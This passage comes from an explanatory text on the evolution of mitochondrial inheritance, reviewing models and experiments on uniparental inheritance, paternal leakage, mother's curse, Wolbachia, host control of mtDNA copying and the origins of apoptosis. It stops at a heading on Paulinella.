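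Suppose ξ is 2 and there are two families. In one, 20% of the mother's mitochondria are defective and 60% of the father's are. In the other, the figures are reversed. If both parents contribute equally, all the offspring have 40% defective mitochondria and a fitness of 0.84. Because the offspring don't differ in fitness, selection has no effect and the average stays at 40%. If only mothers contribute, the offspring in one family have 20% defective mitochondria and a fitness of 0.96, while those in the other have 60% and a fitness of 0.64. Average fitness is lower, at 0.80, but the healthier family leaves more descendants, so the average share of defective mitochondria falls to 36%. Uniparental inheritance therefore reduces average fitness at first, but its benefit builds up over generations.

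Experiments on mice support the second half of this argument. When Kremer, Golder and colleagues increased the differences in mitochondrial DNA between individuals, the burden of mutations fell (*The bottleneck for maternal transmission of mtDNA is linked to purifying selection*, 2025).

The third explanation is that a mixture can be harmful even when both kinds of mitochondria work well. The main evidence comes from a 2012 experiment by Sharpley and colleagues on two normal variants of mouse mitochondrial DNA. Mice with either variant alone were healthy, but mice with both were less active, ate less, had impaired respiration and cognition, and reacted more strongly to stress. The cause is not yet known. The two variants may make proteins that fit together poorly in the energy chain, or the mixture may disrupt signalling in the cell.

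### Could these benefits have made it evolve?

A gene for uniparental inheritance will not necessarily spread just because it benefits the population. Hadjivasiliou, Lane and colleagues modelled this in *Dynamics of mitochondrial inheritance in the evolution of binary mating types* (2013), using a very large population of single-celled organisms in which both gametes normally contributed mitochondria. They then gave 1% of gametes a version of a nuclear gene that excluded the partner's mitochondria. If two gametes with this version fused, both contributed mitochondria.

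With 50 mitochondria per cell, each with a 1% chance of mutating per generation, the gene did slightly worse than its rival for about five generations. It then spread as the benefit of having fewer mutated mitochondria appeared. But it stopped spreading once 10% to 20% of gametes carried it, so only 18% to 32% of matings were uniparental.

The gene for excluding a partner's mitochondria stopped spreading because gametes with the ordinary gene also benefited. When an excluding gamete fuses with an ordinary one, the new cell has only the excluder's cleaner mitochondria. Half the gametes that cell later produces carry the ordinary gene together with the clean mitochondria. As the excluding gene spreads, ordinary gametes improve too, until excluding a partner's mitochondria no longer gives any advantage.

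Hadjivasiliou and colleagues found much the same when they gave the defective mitochondria a copying advantage, or when a good match between mitochondrial and nuclear genes improved fitness. These selfish mitochondria helped the excluding gene spread further, but never to more than half of gametes. Uniparental inheritance became universal only if the population already had two mating types, the excluding gene was tightly linked to one of them, and conditions were demanding, for example 100 mitochondria per cell with a 10% chance of mutation.

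Christie, Schaerf and Beekman (2015), in *Selection against Heteroplasmy Explains the Evolution of Uniparental Inheritance of Mitochondria*, reached a very different result by assuming that mixing mitochondrial variants is itself harmful. Lineages with uniparental inheritance soon carry only one variant, which is the original in some and a new one in others. Their descendants also include gametes without the gene that excludes one parent's mitochondria. When these gametes mate with one another, they increasingly combine different variants, so inheriting from both parents becomes more harmful as uniparental inheritance spreads. In Hadjivasiliou and colleagues' model, by contrast, the spread of the gene improves the mitochondria of cells that lack it.

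If neither variant was better than the other, uniparental inheritance took over in every case that Christie and colleagues tested, even at mutation rates as low as one in 10 billion. It could fail to take over if one variant was much better than the other, or if two excluding gametes could meet and both contributed mitochondria.

Christie and colleagues also object that the conflict explanation needs unrealistic numbers. It requires a mutation rate of about 1% per generation and at least 50 mitochondria per cell, whereas most species with equal-sized gametes have fewer than 20 when the gametes fuse. They compare the 1% with measured rates of one in 10 million to one in 100 million per letter of DNA, but the model's 1% is the rate for a whole mitochondrion. A mitochondrial genome as long as the human one, with 16,600 letters, would have a total rate of roughly 0.02% to 0.2%. This is still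 too low, but by a factor of 6 to 60 instead of at least 100,000, which weakens the objection.

Christie and colleagues' own model also has a weak point, because it assumes that mixing does harm even when the variants differ only by a mutation that has just occurred, whereas the mice carried variants from different lineages. If an even mixture lowers the fitness of a cell with 20 mitochondria by 20%, then under their main formula a single odd mitochondrion lowers it by 0.2%. They acknowledge that nobody knows how different two variants must be before mixing them does harm, or whether it does harm in most eukaryotes.

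The exceptions to uniparental inheritance offer some support for the view that mixing mitochondrial variants is itself harmful. Baker's yeast inherits mitochondria from both parents, but as its cells divide repeatedly, the variants soon separate until each cell has only one. When Christie and colleagues added this sorting to their model, inheritance from both parents could persist if cells had few mitochondria and divided many times before selection acted. In some mussels, sons inherit mitochondria from both parents, but the father's end up mainly in the reproductive organs and the mother's in the rest of the body. Both arrangements limit mixing, but they also limit competition between variants, so they fit the conflict explanation too.

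### When mothers and fathers disagree

Both earlier models treated exclusion as all or nothing. Radzvilavicius and colleagues allowed the father's contribution to change in small steps and asked whether the outcome depends on which parent's genes control that contribution. They assumed that the main benefit of uniparental inheritance is the removal of harmful mutations.

A gene that improves mitochondria benefits most if it stays with them over many generations. If fathers supply 10% of an offspring's mitochondria, then after three generations in the maternal line, 73% of the mitochondria (0.9³) still descend from those the gene started with, compared with 0.1% (0.1³) in the paternal line. A mother's gene can therefore benefit from the slow removal of mutations, while a father's gene benefits mainly from the immediate advantage of mixing.

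When mothers' genes controlled mitochondrial inheritance, evolution led either to equal contributions from both parents or to complete exclusion of the father's mitochondria. Exclusion became the only stable outcome once the mutation rate passed 0.5% or 2% per generation, depending on how quickly harm built up. Both thresholds are also higher than the estimated mutation rate of 0.02% to 0.2%, although complete exclusion could persist at lower rates once it had evolved. When fathers' genes were in control, some of the father's mitochondria were always passed on.

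Radzvilavicius and colleagues conclude that the sexes are in conflict over mitochondrial inheritance. If a new maternal gene completely excludes the father's mitochondria, a paternal gene that lets some of them through can then spread. Repeated rounds of this conflict could explain why species exclude paternal mitochondria in so many different ways.

The argument depends on mixing being good for offspring in the short term, and Christie and colleagues assume the opposite. If mixing usually does as much harm as it did in the mice, fathers' genes would gain little from leakage. Researchers could test this by measuring the fitness of mixed cells in many species, using variants that differ by only a few mutations. For now, the evidence that uniparental inheritance is beneficial is better than the evidence for any account of how it began.

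### How animals exclude the father's mitochondria

Exclusion can happen while sperm form, at fertilisation or afterwards. In *Modes and mechanisms for the inheritance of mitochondria and plastids*, Collier, Farrell and colleagues (2025) expect the early methods to be the most reliable, because later ones can remove whatever they miss. Many species use more than one method.

Human sperm have about 50 to 75 mitochondria but little or no mitochondrial DNA. *Sperm mitochondrial DNA copy number* (Sawant, Mann and Pilsner, 2026) reports that the number of copies falls eight- to tenfold as sperm develop. At about the same time, TFAM, a protein that packages mitochondrial DNA and helps to copy it, moves from the mitochondria to the nucleus. Clínic Barcelona's *Scientists discover the molecular basis* says this relocation may explain some male infertility, since the sperm of infertile men with few,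 poorly moving sperm contain more mitochondrial DNA.

How TFAM stays out of the mitochondria is less clear. One proposal was that sperm cells attach phosphate groups to the part of the protein that marks it for import. Kozhukhar, Bai and Alexeyev (2025), in *Phosphomimetic Experiments Do Not Support a Causal Role for TFAM Phosphorylation*, replaced the amino acids in question with ones that mimic attached phosphates. Cultured cells with the altered protein still maintained their mitochondrial DNA. Sperm may differ from cultured cells, but the result makes it unlikely that phosphate groups alone keep TFAM out.

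In some animals, the fertilised egg destroys the mitochondria that the sperm brings in. *Phenotyping of post-fertilization sperm mitophagy determinants* reports that in cattle and pigs, sperm mitochondria are tagged in the testis with ubiquitin, which marks them for destruction after fertilisation. *Conserved components of the macroautophagy machinery in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that embryos of the worm *C. elegans* digest paternal mitochondria so quickly that they are almost undetectable by the 16-cell stage.

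Fruit flies remove nearly all the mitochondrial DNA from their sperm before the sperm mature. In *Poldip2 promotes mtDNA elimination during Drosophila spermatogenesis to ensure maternal inheritance*, Wang, Meerod and colleagues (2025) examined 4,621 mutant fly lines and found 47 whose sperm kept substantial amounts. They traced one of these failures to the gene for Poldip2, a protein that binds mitochondrial DNA. When they disabled the gene, each sperm kept at least 6.6 copies of the DNA on average.

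An egg has about 10 million copies of mitochondrial DNA, so the father's share should start at roughly 0.0001%. Wang and colleagues mated males with a defective *poldip2* gene to females carrying mitochondrial DNA from *Drosophila yakuba*. They found the father's mitochondrial DNA in the adult offspring of all six crosses, at between 0.014% and 0.185%. In most crosses this was about a hundred times the expected starting share. They found none when the fathers were normal. They chose this pairing because the father's DNA had a strong copying advantage over the mother's, so the increase would usually be smaller. The result shows why removing nearly all of the father's DNA may not be enough if the rest can outcompete the mother's.

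The proteins involved differ between species. Worms and flies use an enzyme called endonuclease G to break down sperm mitochondrial DNA, but mice do not need it (*Endonuclease G is dispensable for sperm mitochondrial DNA elimination during spermatogenesis*). This variety is consistent with a long conflict between the sexes, but also with the simpler possibility that different lineages independently evolved ways to exclude paternal mitochondria.

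### How much gets through

Paternal leakage is more common than biologists once thought. *Paternal leakage of mitochondrial DNA is genetically controlled in Drosophila* (Parakatselaki, Zapri and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 0.66% in laboratory crosses of *Drosophila simulans* and about 6% in natural populations of *D. melanogaster*.

Their own experiment tested whether leakage is just an accident. They mated females from 15 wild-derived lines of *D. simulans* with males from one laboratory strain of a related species, *D. mauritiana*. Because the males shared a strain, differences between the crosses should mostly reflect the mothers. The share of offspring with detectable paternal DNA ranged from 11% to 47% between lines. In a second experiment, the lines that had leaked most again leaked more than the others. The researchers estimate that genetic differences account for 46% to 74%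 of the variation, depending on the method.

Sons and daughters differed even more than the lines did, with paternal mitochondrial DNA in about 50% of sons and 1.3% of daughters. Parakatselaki and colleagues suggest that selection has made exclusion stricter in daughters because only they pass mitochondria on. If so, most paternal mitochondrial DNA that leaks into offspring is not passed on again. However, these offspring were hybrids between species, and an egg may fail to recognise sperm mitochondria from another species, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often leakage occurs in ordinary matings.

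*Evidence for Paternal Mitochondrial DNA Leakage in Diploid Hybrid Fish Lineages* reports that leaked paternal sequences in hybrid fish persisted into the next generation. Rare leakage may be useful because it lets mitochondrial DNA from different families recombine, which slows the build-up of harmful mutations. According to Collier and colleagues, leakage can also rescue plant hybrids whose chloroplasts are a poor match for their nuclear genes.

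In humans, the evidence for paternal leakage has mostly not held up. *Inheritance of mitochondrial DNA in humans* describes the most prominent recent claim, by Luo and colleagues, who reported three families that seemed to inherit mitochondrial DNA from fathers. Paternal variants made up as much as 40% of the mitochondrial DNA they detected, and the level stayed stable for generations.

A larger study, *Nuclear-mitochondrial DNA segments resemble paternally inherited mitochondrial DNA in humans*, examined 11,035 children and both their parents, and found seven children who appeared to have inherited mitochondrial DNA from their fathers. In all seven families, the father had probably passed on a large insertion of mitochondrial DNA in his nuclear genome, which a standard test can mistake for DNA from the mitochondria themselves. The study found no evidence of true paternal transmission, though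 it cannot rule out events too rare to appear in a sample of that size.

Variation inherited from the mother can also look like leakage. *Strict maternal inheritance of chloroplast and mitochondrial genomes in Bryum argenteum* reports that offspring of this moss seemed to have too much paternal-type mitochondrial DNA at some sites, but that the mother already carried low levels of the same variants. Claims of leakage are therefore more convincing when researchers have compared the offspring closely with the mother and checked the nuclear genome.

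### Why mothers' mitochondria can harm sons

Because children inherit mitochondria only from their mother, a son's mitochondria reach no descendants, however many children he has. A mitochondrial mutation that made daughters 1% more fertile and all sons sterile could therefore spread, and one that harmed only sons could become common by chance. Biologists call this effect "mother's curse".

Fred Hutch's *'Mother's Curse' mutation — harmful to males but not females* (2016) describes a mutation that Maulik Patel, Harmit Malik and colleagues found in fruit flies. It disrupts sperm development, leaving the sperm "a tangled mess", but does not harm females.

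The effect may extend beyond single mutations. *The influence of sex-specific factors on biological transformations and health outcomes* summarises a comparison by Innocenti and colleagues of fly strains that differed only in their mitochondrial DNA. The differences strongly affected the activity of about 10% of the nuclear genes tested in males, but had little effect in females. Mother's curse would predict this if selection had removed most mutations that disturb females. But a change in gene activity is not necessarily harmful, so this is less direct evidence than the sperm mutation.

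Some researchers hope to use the effect against pests. *Toward the Development of the Trojan Female Technique in Pest Insects* reports that mitochondrial variants affect reproduction specifically in the males of one seed beetle species. Breeders would release females whose mitochondria lower the fertility of their male descendants. Because the females would reproduce normally, selection would remove the variant only slowly.

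Nuclear genes can limit the damage. A male passes half of his nuclear genes to each of his offspring, so a nuclear mutation that restores his fertility has an advantage. Selection can also act on mitochondria through males if females often mate with their brothers, because a female with a sterile brother then has fewer offspring. Neither process prevents the harmful mitochondrial mutation from arising and initially spreading.

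### Plants that make no pollen

The same conflict is easier to see in plants that produce both seeds and pollen. Some have mitochondrial variants that stop them from making working pollen, a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility. The genes responsible often form when pieces of mitochondrial DNA join in an unusual order.

Plants usually pass on their mitochondria through seeds but not pollen. If a mitochondrial variant stops a plant from making pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to make 10% more seeds, the variant leaves 10% more descendants and spreads. But on average, a plant passes on as many copies of its nuclear genes through pollen as through seeds, so without pollen it would have to make twice as many seeds to pass on the same number.

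As pollen becomes scarce, each plant that still makes it fertilises more seeds, so a nuclear gene that restores pollen production can spread quickly. *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* treats these restorer genes as a clear case of nuclear genes evolving to compensate for a damaging mitochondrial variant. Many restorer genes block or destroy the RNA made from the sterility gene.

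Once a restorer gene is common, the sterility gene can remain hidden because the plants look healthy. Breeders can uncover it by crossing distant populations, since some offspring inherit the mitochondria without the restorer. A host and its mitochondria may therefore appear to cooperate when the nucleus is suppressing a conflict.

### *Wolbachia* and the limits of maternal inheritance

The insect bacterium *Wolbachia* also passes mainly from mothers to offspring through the egg. As with mitochondria, reproduction by infected sons does not directly help it spread. *Wolbachia* has far more genes than a mitochondrion, and some strains use them to change how their hosts reproduce.

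In some hosts, *Wolbachia* kills sons, which can leave more food for their infected sisters. In others, it turns genetic males into females or lets females reproduce without mating. Each of these effects raises the proportion of females that are infected.

A more common strategy is cytoplasmic incompatibility. *Wolbachia* alters the sperm of infected males so that embryos die unless the egg carries a compatible strain. Infected females can mate with any male, but uninfected females lose offspring when they mate with infected males.

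This can spread an infection that makes its hosts less fertile. Suppose an uninfected female has 100 surviving offspring and an infected one has 90, every embryo from an incompatible mating dies, and infected mothers always pass on the bacterium. If 5% of males are infected, uninfected females average 95 offspring and the infection declines. If 30% are infected, uninfected females average 70, fewer than the 90 of infected females, and the infection spreads. It spreads whenever it starts above 10%.

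Once every insect is infected, each female has 90 offspring, fewer than before *Wolbachia* arrived. But the insects now depend on the bacterium, because a female that lost it would have only infected males to mate with and would produce no offspring.

Some strains of the bacteria help their hosts, including the one that evolved to make its fruit flies more fertile. Inheritance through mothers favours such a change because an infected female with more daughters also passes on more bacteria. But it favours any change that produces relatively more infected daughters, including one that harms uninfected females. Mitochondria have lost most of the genes they might have used to manipulate their hosts in these ways, though new ones can still arise, as the sterility genes in plant mitochondria did.

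## Host control over copying, division and supply

Human mitochondria have no genes for copying their own DNA, so they rely on the host to do it. "Host control of replication" covers four things: how many copies of mitochondrial DNA a cell has, which variants make up those copies, when mitochondria divide, and which mitochondria the cell destroys. Each can change without the others. A mitochondrion can divide without copying any DNA, and a cell can keep 1,000 copies while a harmful variant replaces the normal one.

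### How a cell copies mitochondrial DNA

Copying starts in the main non-coding region of the mitochondrial genome, where an enzyme begins to make RNA from the DNA. If the enzyme keeps going, it makes RNA from the genes. Often it stops after a short distance, and the short piece of RNA it leaves behind serves as a primer, a starting piece to which the DNA polymerase POLG can add DNA letters. A helicase called Twinkle separates the two old strands so that POLG can copy them. Many new strands stop early, and the rest continue around the circular genome until there is a second copy.

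TFAM, the protein that packages mitochondrial DNA, strongly affects how many copies of that DNA a cell keeps. The cell can lower that number by breaking down TFAM with the enzyme LONP1, according to the review *Mitochondrial ATP-Dependent Proteases*.

The genes for all these proteins are in the nucleus, but some came from neither the bacterium nor the host's archaeal ancestors. Sloan and colleagues note that proteins derived from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have replaced some of the bacterium's original copying machinery.

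### What human genomes show

In *Nuclear genetic control of mtDNA copy number and heteroplasmy in humans*, Gupta, Kanai and colleagues (2023) looked for nuclear variants that affect mitochondrial DNA. They used blood samples from 274,832 people in two health studies, UK Biobank and the American programme All of Us.

Copies are hard to count accurately in blood because different blood cells contain different amounts of mitochondrial DNA. The mix of cells explained about 23% of the variation between people. Before the team corrected for this mix, a low count was associated with a higher risk of 20 common diseases, but afterwards only the link with osteoarthritis remained. The corrected average in UK Biobank was about 62 copies per cell, and it fell by about 2% per decade of age.

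The team found 92 nuclear variants associated with the corrected count, in 46 regions of the genome. Several were in or near genes for the copying machinery, including TFAM, Twinkle and LONP1. Others were near genes that help make the building blocks of DNA. Common nuclear variants together explained about 4% of the variation in copy number, while the type of mitochondrial DNA a person had inherited explained less than 0.5%.

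The four per cent figure measures only differences between people, not how much copying depends on the host's genes. If everyone had identical genes for the copying machinery, those genes would explain none of the variation, even though no copying could happen without them. Rare mutations are better evidence of their importance, since defects in some of these genes cause diseases in which patients lose much of their mitochondrial DNA or accumulate large deletions in it.

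Nuclear genes also influence which variants of mitochondrial DNA are common within a person. Nearly everyone in the study had more than one variant. For each of 39 variants, Gupta and colleagues tested whether carriers' nuclear genes predicted the share of their mitochondrial DNA that had the variant. They found 42 associations in 20 regions of the nuclear genome, nine of which affected more than one variant. The effects were similar when the team repeated the analysis in 96,698 people from All of Us.

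People mostly inherit these mixtures from their mothers, and nuclear genes then seem to shift the proportions, probably because the copying machinery works better on some variants than on others. If the nuclear genes were instead causing new mutations, they should also predict who has a variant at all, but the team found little sign of this. Most of the variants were small insertions or deletions outside the protein-coding genes, so the study is better evidence that the nucleus can favour one variant over another than that it favours the healthier one.

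The host makes the machinery that copies mitochondrial DNA, but the DNA's own sequence can also affect how efficiently that machinery works. More than half of people carry a variant at position 302 that changes the length of a run of identical letters in the region where the cell switches from making RNA to copying DNA. People with longer runs had fewer copies of mitochondrial DNA, and the effect was about as large as that of the nuclear variant near TFAM.

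### Division and destruction

Most bacteria divide from the inside, using a protein ring that forms against the inner face of the cell membrane. Animal mitochondria have lost this ring, and the host divides them from the outside. In humans, a protein called DRP1 gathers from the surrounding fluid, wraps around the mitochondrion in a spiral and tightens until the mitochondrion splits. DRP1 belongs to the dynamin family of proteins, which reshape membranes. Nuclear genes encode both DRP1 and the family members that join mitochondria together. Of these, mitofusins fuse the outer membranes and OPA1 fuses the inner ones.

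Mitochondria constantly split and fuse, so division does not reproduce them the way it reproduces a bacterium. Cutting one long mitochondrion into ten short ones creates no new DNA. Splitting and fusing are still connected to DNA copying, since Gupta and colleagues found that variants near both human mitofusin genes were associated with mitochondrial DNA copy number. In worms, losing a mitofusin fragments the mitochondria and weakens the voltage across their inner membranes, according to *Autophagy compensates for defects in mitochondrial dynamics*.

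Fusion also makes it harder for the cell to detect faulty DNA. When mitochondria fuse, they share proteins, so a faulty genome can use proteins made from a normal one. Sequeira and colleagues point out that in a cell with both normal and mutant mitochondrial DNA, poor respiration may affect all of it. The cell then cannot easily identify the faulty copies from a mitochondrion's performance. Division helps because it can separate a failing part from the rest.

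The cell can then digest the failing part, a process called mitophagy. The best-understood version uses protein import as a test of health. A healthy mitochondrion pulls in the protein PINK1 and breaks it down. If the voltage across the inner membrane collapses, import fails and PINK1 builds up on the surface. PINK1 then recruits the protein Parkin, which helps attach ubiquitin tags that mark the mitochondrion for destruction. The genes for PINK1 and Parkin are also in the nucleus.

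Mitophagy does help control harmful DNA. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *LONP-1 and ATFS-1 sustain deleterious heteroplasmy by promoting mtDNA replication*, studied worms with *uaDf5*, the deletion that stabilizes in about 60% of the mitochondrial DNA. When they removed the worm version of Parkin, the amount of DNA with the deletion rose.

But the cell destroys whole mitochondria, not individual genomes. According to the review *UPRmt regulation and output*, each mitochondrion in most animal cells has 5 to 10 copies of its DNA. If six of eight copies are faulty, digesting the mitochondrion also destroys the two good ones. If only two are faulty, the mitochondrion will probably work well enough to avoid being digested.

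### Supply in both directions

The host controls what enters the mitochondrion as well as how it multiplies. It makes nearly all of the mitochondrion's proteins, along with most of the machinery that supplies building blocks for new DNA. Variants near two genes involved in this supply, *DGUOK* and *PNP*, had some of the strongest links to heteroplasmy in Gupta and colleagues' study. Supply may therefore affect which versions of mitochondrial DNA become more common, as well as how much mitochondrial DNA there is.

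The host also makes the carrier in the inner membrane that lets ATP out. The carrier swaps one ATP inside for one ADP outside. Cells produce ADP when they use ATP for energy, and the mitochondrion turns it back into ATP. ATP has four negative charges and ADP has three, so each swap moves one negative charge outwards. The inside of a working mitochondrion is negatively charged, which drives the exchange towards exporting ATP.

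The exchange can also reverse if respiration fails. ATP then enters the mitochondrion from the rest of the cell, and the enzyme that normally makes ATP breaks it down instead, pumping protons out to maintain some of the voltage. This helps cells without mitochondrial DNA, such as some petite yeast, keep their mitochondria working.

*Rickettsia* takes ATP from its hosts through a carrier unrelated to the mitochondrion's. So if the mitochondrion's ancestor was an energy parasite with a carrier like that of *Rickettsia*, evolution must have replaced that carrier rather than reversing it.

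Some hosts now supply every protein in the organelle. The intestinal parasite *Giardia* has 40 to 50 shrunken mitochondria with no DNA, as Collier and colleagues describe. The parasite has no mitochondrial genome to copy, but it still has to build, divide and pass on these organelles.

### When the host's responses help harmful DNA

A host that controls the copying machinery can still accumulate harmful mitochondrial DNA. Suppose a cell starts with 900 normal copies and 100 with a harmful deletion. In each round it loses half of each kind, then makes enough new copies to return to a total of 1,000. If both kinds copy equally fast, their shares stay the same. If copies with the deletion replicate 10% faster, they make up about 54 of the 500 new copies instead of 50, so their total rises to 104. After about 46 such rounds, more than half of the cell's 1,000 copies carry the deletion. The cell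 never corrects this because it regulates only the total number of copies.

A cell that responded to the number of working copies would instead accumulate harmful ones. If 60% of its DNA carried a deletion and it kept making DNA until it had 1,000 normal copies, it would end up with 2,500 copies, 1,500 of them harmful.

Worms seem closer to this second case. Gitschlag, Kirby and colleagues (2016), in *Homeostatic Responses Regulate Selfish Mitochondrial Genome Dynamics in C. elegans*, found that *uaDf5* multiplies without reducing the amount of normal DNA. They propose that it exploits the cell's control of copy number. Yang and colleagues likewise found that worms with the deletion had more mitochondrial DNA in total. Worms with only normal DNA also made more of it when the researchers impaired respiration, which suggests that worms respond to poor function and not just to a low count.

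Well-fed worms make more mitochondrial DNA in the developing tissue that produces eggs and sperm. Gitschlag and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the deletion depends on this extra production to spread within worms.

Yang and colleagues worked out how one protective response, the mitochondrial unfolded protein response, helps the deletion. It involves ATFS-1, a protein with one signal that directs it to the mitochondrion and another that directs it to the nucleus. Healthy mitochondria import most of it, and LONP-1, the worm version of LONP1, breaks it down there. When mitochondria work poorly, they import less, and some ATFS-1 goes to the nucleus, where it switches on genes that help mitochondria recover.

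ATFS-1 also acts inside failing mitochondria, where it isn't broken down. It attaches to the mitochondrial DNA and helps the polymerase attach as well. This could help a mitochondrion recover from a temporary problem, but if the DNA itself is faulty, the cell copies more of the faulty DNA. In worms with *uaDf5*, both ATFS-1 and the polymerase attached mainly to DNA with the deletion. Worms that lacked ATFS-1 could not maintain the deletion.

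To find out which of ATFS-1's two roles mattered, the team disabled the signal that directs it to the nucleus. When they impaired respiration in these worms, more polymerase still attached to the mitochondrial DNA, and the amount of that DNA still rose. ATFS-1 therefore promotes copying from inside the mitochondrion, without needing to switch on genes in the nucleus.

The response may also protect harmful DNA from destruction. Gitschlag, Kirby and colleagues concluded that it shields the *uaDf5* deletion from mitophagy. Yang and colleagues found that removing ATFS-1 reduced *uaDf5* levels even in worms without Parkin, so protection from Parkin can't be the whole explanation. But cells can also destroy mitochondria without Parkin, and ATFS-1 could both promote copying and reduce destruction.

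Blocking LONP-1 was beneficial, even though LONP-1 is a quality-control enzyme. In worms with only normal DNA, blocking it increased ATFS-1 binding to that DNA about fivefold. In worms with both normal DNA and the deletion, it gave normal DNA the same help with copying as the deletion, which lowered the deletion's share and restored respiration. It had similar benefits in cultured human cells with mixed DNA. The drug bardoxolone blocks the human enzyme, but *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* urges caution because some patients had heart failure when taking it in trials for diabetic kidney disease.

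Host control is also incomplete in healthy people. Gupta and colleagues found that single-letter changes in mitochondrial DNA increase sharply after age 70. About one in 192 people in UK Biobank carried at least one of ten well-known disease-causing variants. Many carriers have enough normal mitochondrial DNA to avoid serious illness.

### Can a mitochondrion kill its host?

Mitochondria take part in apoptosis, an orderly form of cell death that animals use to shape developing tissues and remove damaged cells. According to the review *Apoptosis as an evolutionary battleground*, the proteins Bax and Bak respond to stress by forming openings in the mitochondrion's outer membrane. Cytochrome c, which normally carries electrons in the energy chain, leaks out and helps activate caspases, enzymes that dismantle the cell by cutting its proteins. Other leaked proteins help cut up the DNA in the nucleus.

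Much of programmed cell death happens in the mitochondrion, but this gives mitochondrial genes little leverage over the host because they have little control over the process. Bax, Bak, cytochrome c and the caspases all come from nuclear genes, while the 13 proteins that human mitochondria still make are all parts of the energy chain. A mutation in mitochondrial DNA can make a cell more likely to die by damaging respiration, but this usually doesn't help the mutation spread, because it is lost when the cell dies.

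This may have been different when the bacterium still had its own genes for these proteins. The biologist Guido Kroemer proposed that today's death-inducing proteins descend from toxins that the bacterium used against its host. A later version of the idea compares them to the toxin–antitoxin systems carried by some small rings of bacterial DNA. A bacterium that loses such a ring dies because its antitoxin runs out before the toxin does (Durand and Ramsey 2023, *The concepts and origins of cell mortality*). The mitochondrion's ancestor could have made itself indispensable in the same way. *Regulated Cell Death in Fungi, the Role of Metacaspases and Assay Techniques* calls the possible result "mutual addiction".

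The best evidence that apoptosis has a bacterial origin comes from comparing genes. Klim, Gładki and colleagues (2018), in *Ancestral State Reconstruction of the Apoptosis Machinery*, traced several families of cell-death proteins through animals, fungi, plants and single-celled eukaryotes. They concluded that the mitochondrion's ancestor had caspases, the related metacaspases, and three DNA-cutting enzymes now involved in apoptosis. They interpret this variety as a sign of an arms race between bacterium and host. But eukaryotes have acquired genes from many bacteria, so these genes could have come from a different one. Even if they came from the mitochondrion's ancestor, they may not have been weapons.

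Klim and colleagues' own experiment suggests a more ordinary function. They deleted genes for death-related proteins in yeast, one at a time, and grew each altered strain in competition with normal yeast. Losing the main death-related proteins was an advantage without oxygen but a disadvantage with it, even though nothing in the experiment was meant to kill the cells. This fits the proteins' other known functions, such as passing electrons into the energy chain or helping mitochondrial DNA recombine. Yeast may therefore keep these proteins because they help it respire, with death as a side effect. That would explain why the proteins survived, whether or not they were once used as toxins.

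In *The Distribution of Genes Associated With Regulated Cell Death* (2020), Teulière, Bernard and Bapteste searched 67 species of single-celled eukaryotes for genes linked to apoptosis. The 51 species with ordinary oxygen-using mitochondria had an average of 6.9 of these genes, while five species whose shrunken mitochondria no longer make ATP had an average of 2.0. This difference supports a link between mitochondria and apoptosis, but parasites also had fewer of the genes than other species, and parasites often lose genes of many kinds.

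The oxymonad *Monocercomonoides exilis* has no mitochondria, yet it still has a DNA-cutting enzyme and two metacaspases of the kinds linked to apoptosis. Nobody has shown that it uses them for cell death. If these enzymes came from the mitochondrion's ancestor, their genes remained after the organelle was lost. But Záhonová and colleagues found no genes of alphaproteobacterial descent in the oxymonads, which suggests that these genes came from somewhere else. Descent is hard to trace over two billion years, so the finding counts against Klim and colleagues' account but does not refute it.

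Durand and Ramsey object more broadly that bacteria can self-destruct too, so programmed cell death probably evolved long before mitochondria. They think it most likely began as a defence against viruses, since an infected cell that dies early can stop the virus from spreading to its relatives. Experiments support this, because groups of bacteria with a suicide mechanism outcompeted groups without one when viruses were present. Durand and Ramsey would also call death from an addiction system "forced", not "programmed", because it benefits the invading genes and not the cell's relatives. These arguments count against addiction as the origin of all programmed cell death. They are weaker against Kroemer's proposal, which concerns only apoptosis in eukaryotes, because the mitochondrion's ancestor could have brought in proteins that first evolved as a defence against viruses.

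Even if the bacterium once addicted its host, gene transfer would have weakened the addiction. An addiction system works only if losing the invader also means losing the gene for the antidote. Once that gene had moved to the nucleus, a host could lose the mitochondrion and keep making the antidote. Addiction could therefore have helped keep the partners together early on, but it can't explain why nearly all eukaryotes still have mitochondria.

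## What younger organelles and laboratory symbioses show

Most of the evidence for which fate-binding mechanism came first in the mitochondrion has disappeared over two billion years, but younger partnerships preserve more evidence of how they developed. Several single-celled eukaryotes took in bacteria roughly 100 million years ago, and researchers have put bacteria into new hosts in the laboratory. If a host controls its bacterium's division even though none of the bacterium's genes have moved to the nucleus, host control does not depend on gene transfer.

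### What makes an endosymbiont an organelle

Biologists have used gene transfer, protein import and synchronised division to distinguish organelles from endosymbionts, and protein import is the most common choice. *Evolving a photosynthetic organelle*, published in 2012, describes general agreement that an organelle must be able to import proteins whose genes are in the host's nucleus. It also calls gene transfer a necessary but not sufficient step. Genome loss can't distinguish the two, because the *Buchnera* bacteria of aphids have lost roughly as much of their genomes as the photosynthetic organelles of the amoeba *Paulinella*, and biologists do not usually call *Buchnera* an organelle.

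Oborník (2019), in *In the beginning was the word*, objects that there is no natural border between endosymbionts and organelles. Some biologists require that a gene has moved to the nucleus and that its protein returns to the endosymbiont. Oborník asks whether one such gene would be enough, since a patient who has to get one protein from outside is still human. Oborník instead counts an endosymbiont as an organelle only when it has lost its whole genome, which would make the DNA-free mitochondria of some parasites organelles and ours bacteria. This rule is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of dependence because it puts a human mitochondrion, which makes 13 of its more than 1,100 proteins, in the same class as a bacterium that makes all of its own.

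*Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* (Sørensen, Stiller and colleagues, 2024) draws a more useful distinction between two kinds of protein that hosts send into bacteria. Some replace proteins the bacteria can no longer make, while others, called effectors, only change how the bacteria behave. A bacterium that receives only effectors and nutrients should in principle survive outside the host if researchers supply the right nutrients, but one that needs replacement proteins should not. The paper therefore reserves the term "genetically integrated" for bacteria that depend on replacements.

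Legumes, the plant family of peas and beans, show why import alone is a poor test. Bacteria called rhizobia live in their roots and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The legume *Medicago truncatula* has about 700 small proteins for controlling them. Inside the root, the bacteria swell, copy their genomes repeatedly and lose the ability to reproduce. Yet each new plant must pick up rhizobia from the soil, where they live independently with genomes of 5 to 10 million letters. The plant controls their reproduction without having inherited them or taken over any of their essential genes.

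### The photosynthetic bodies of *Paulinella*

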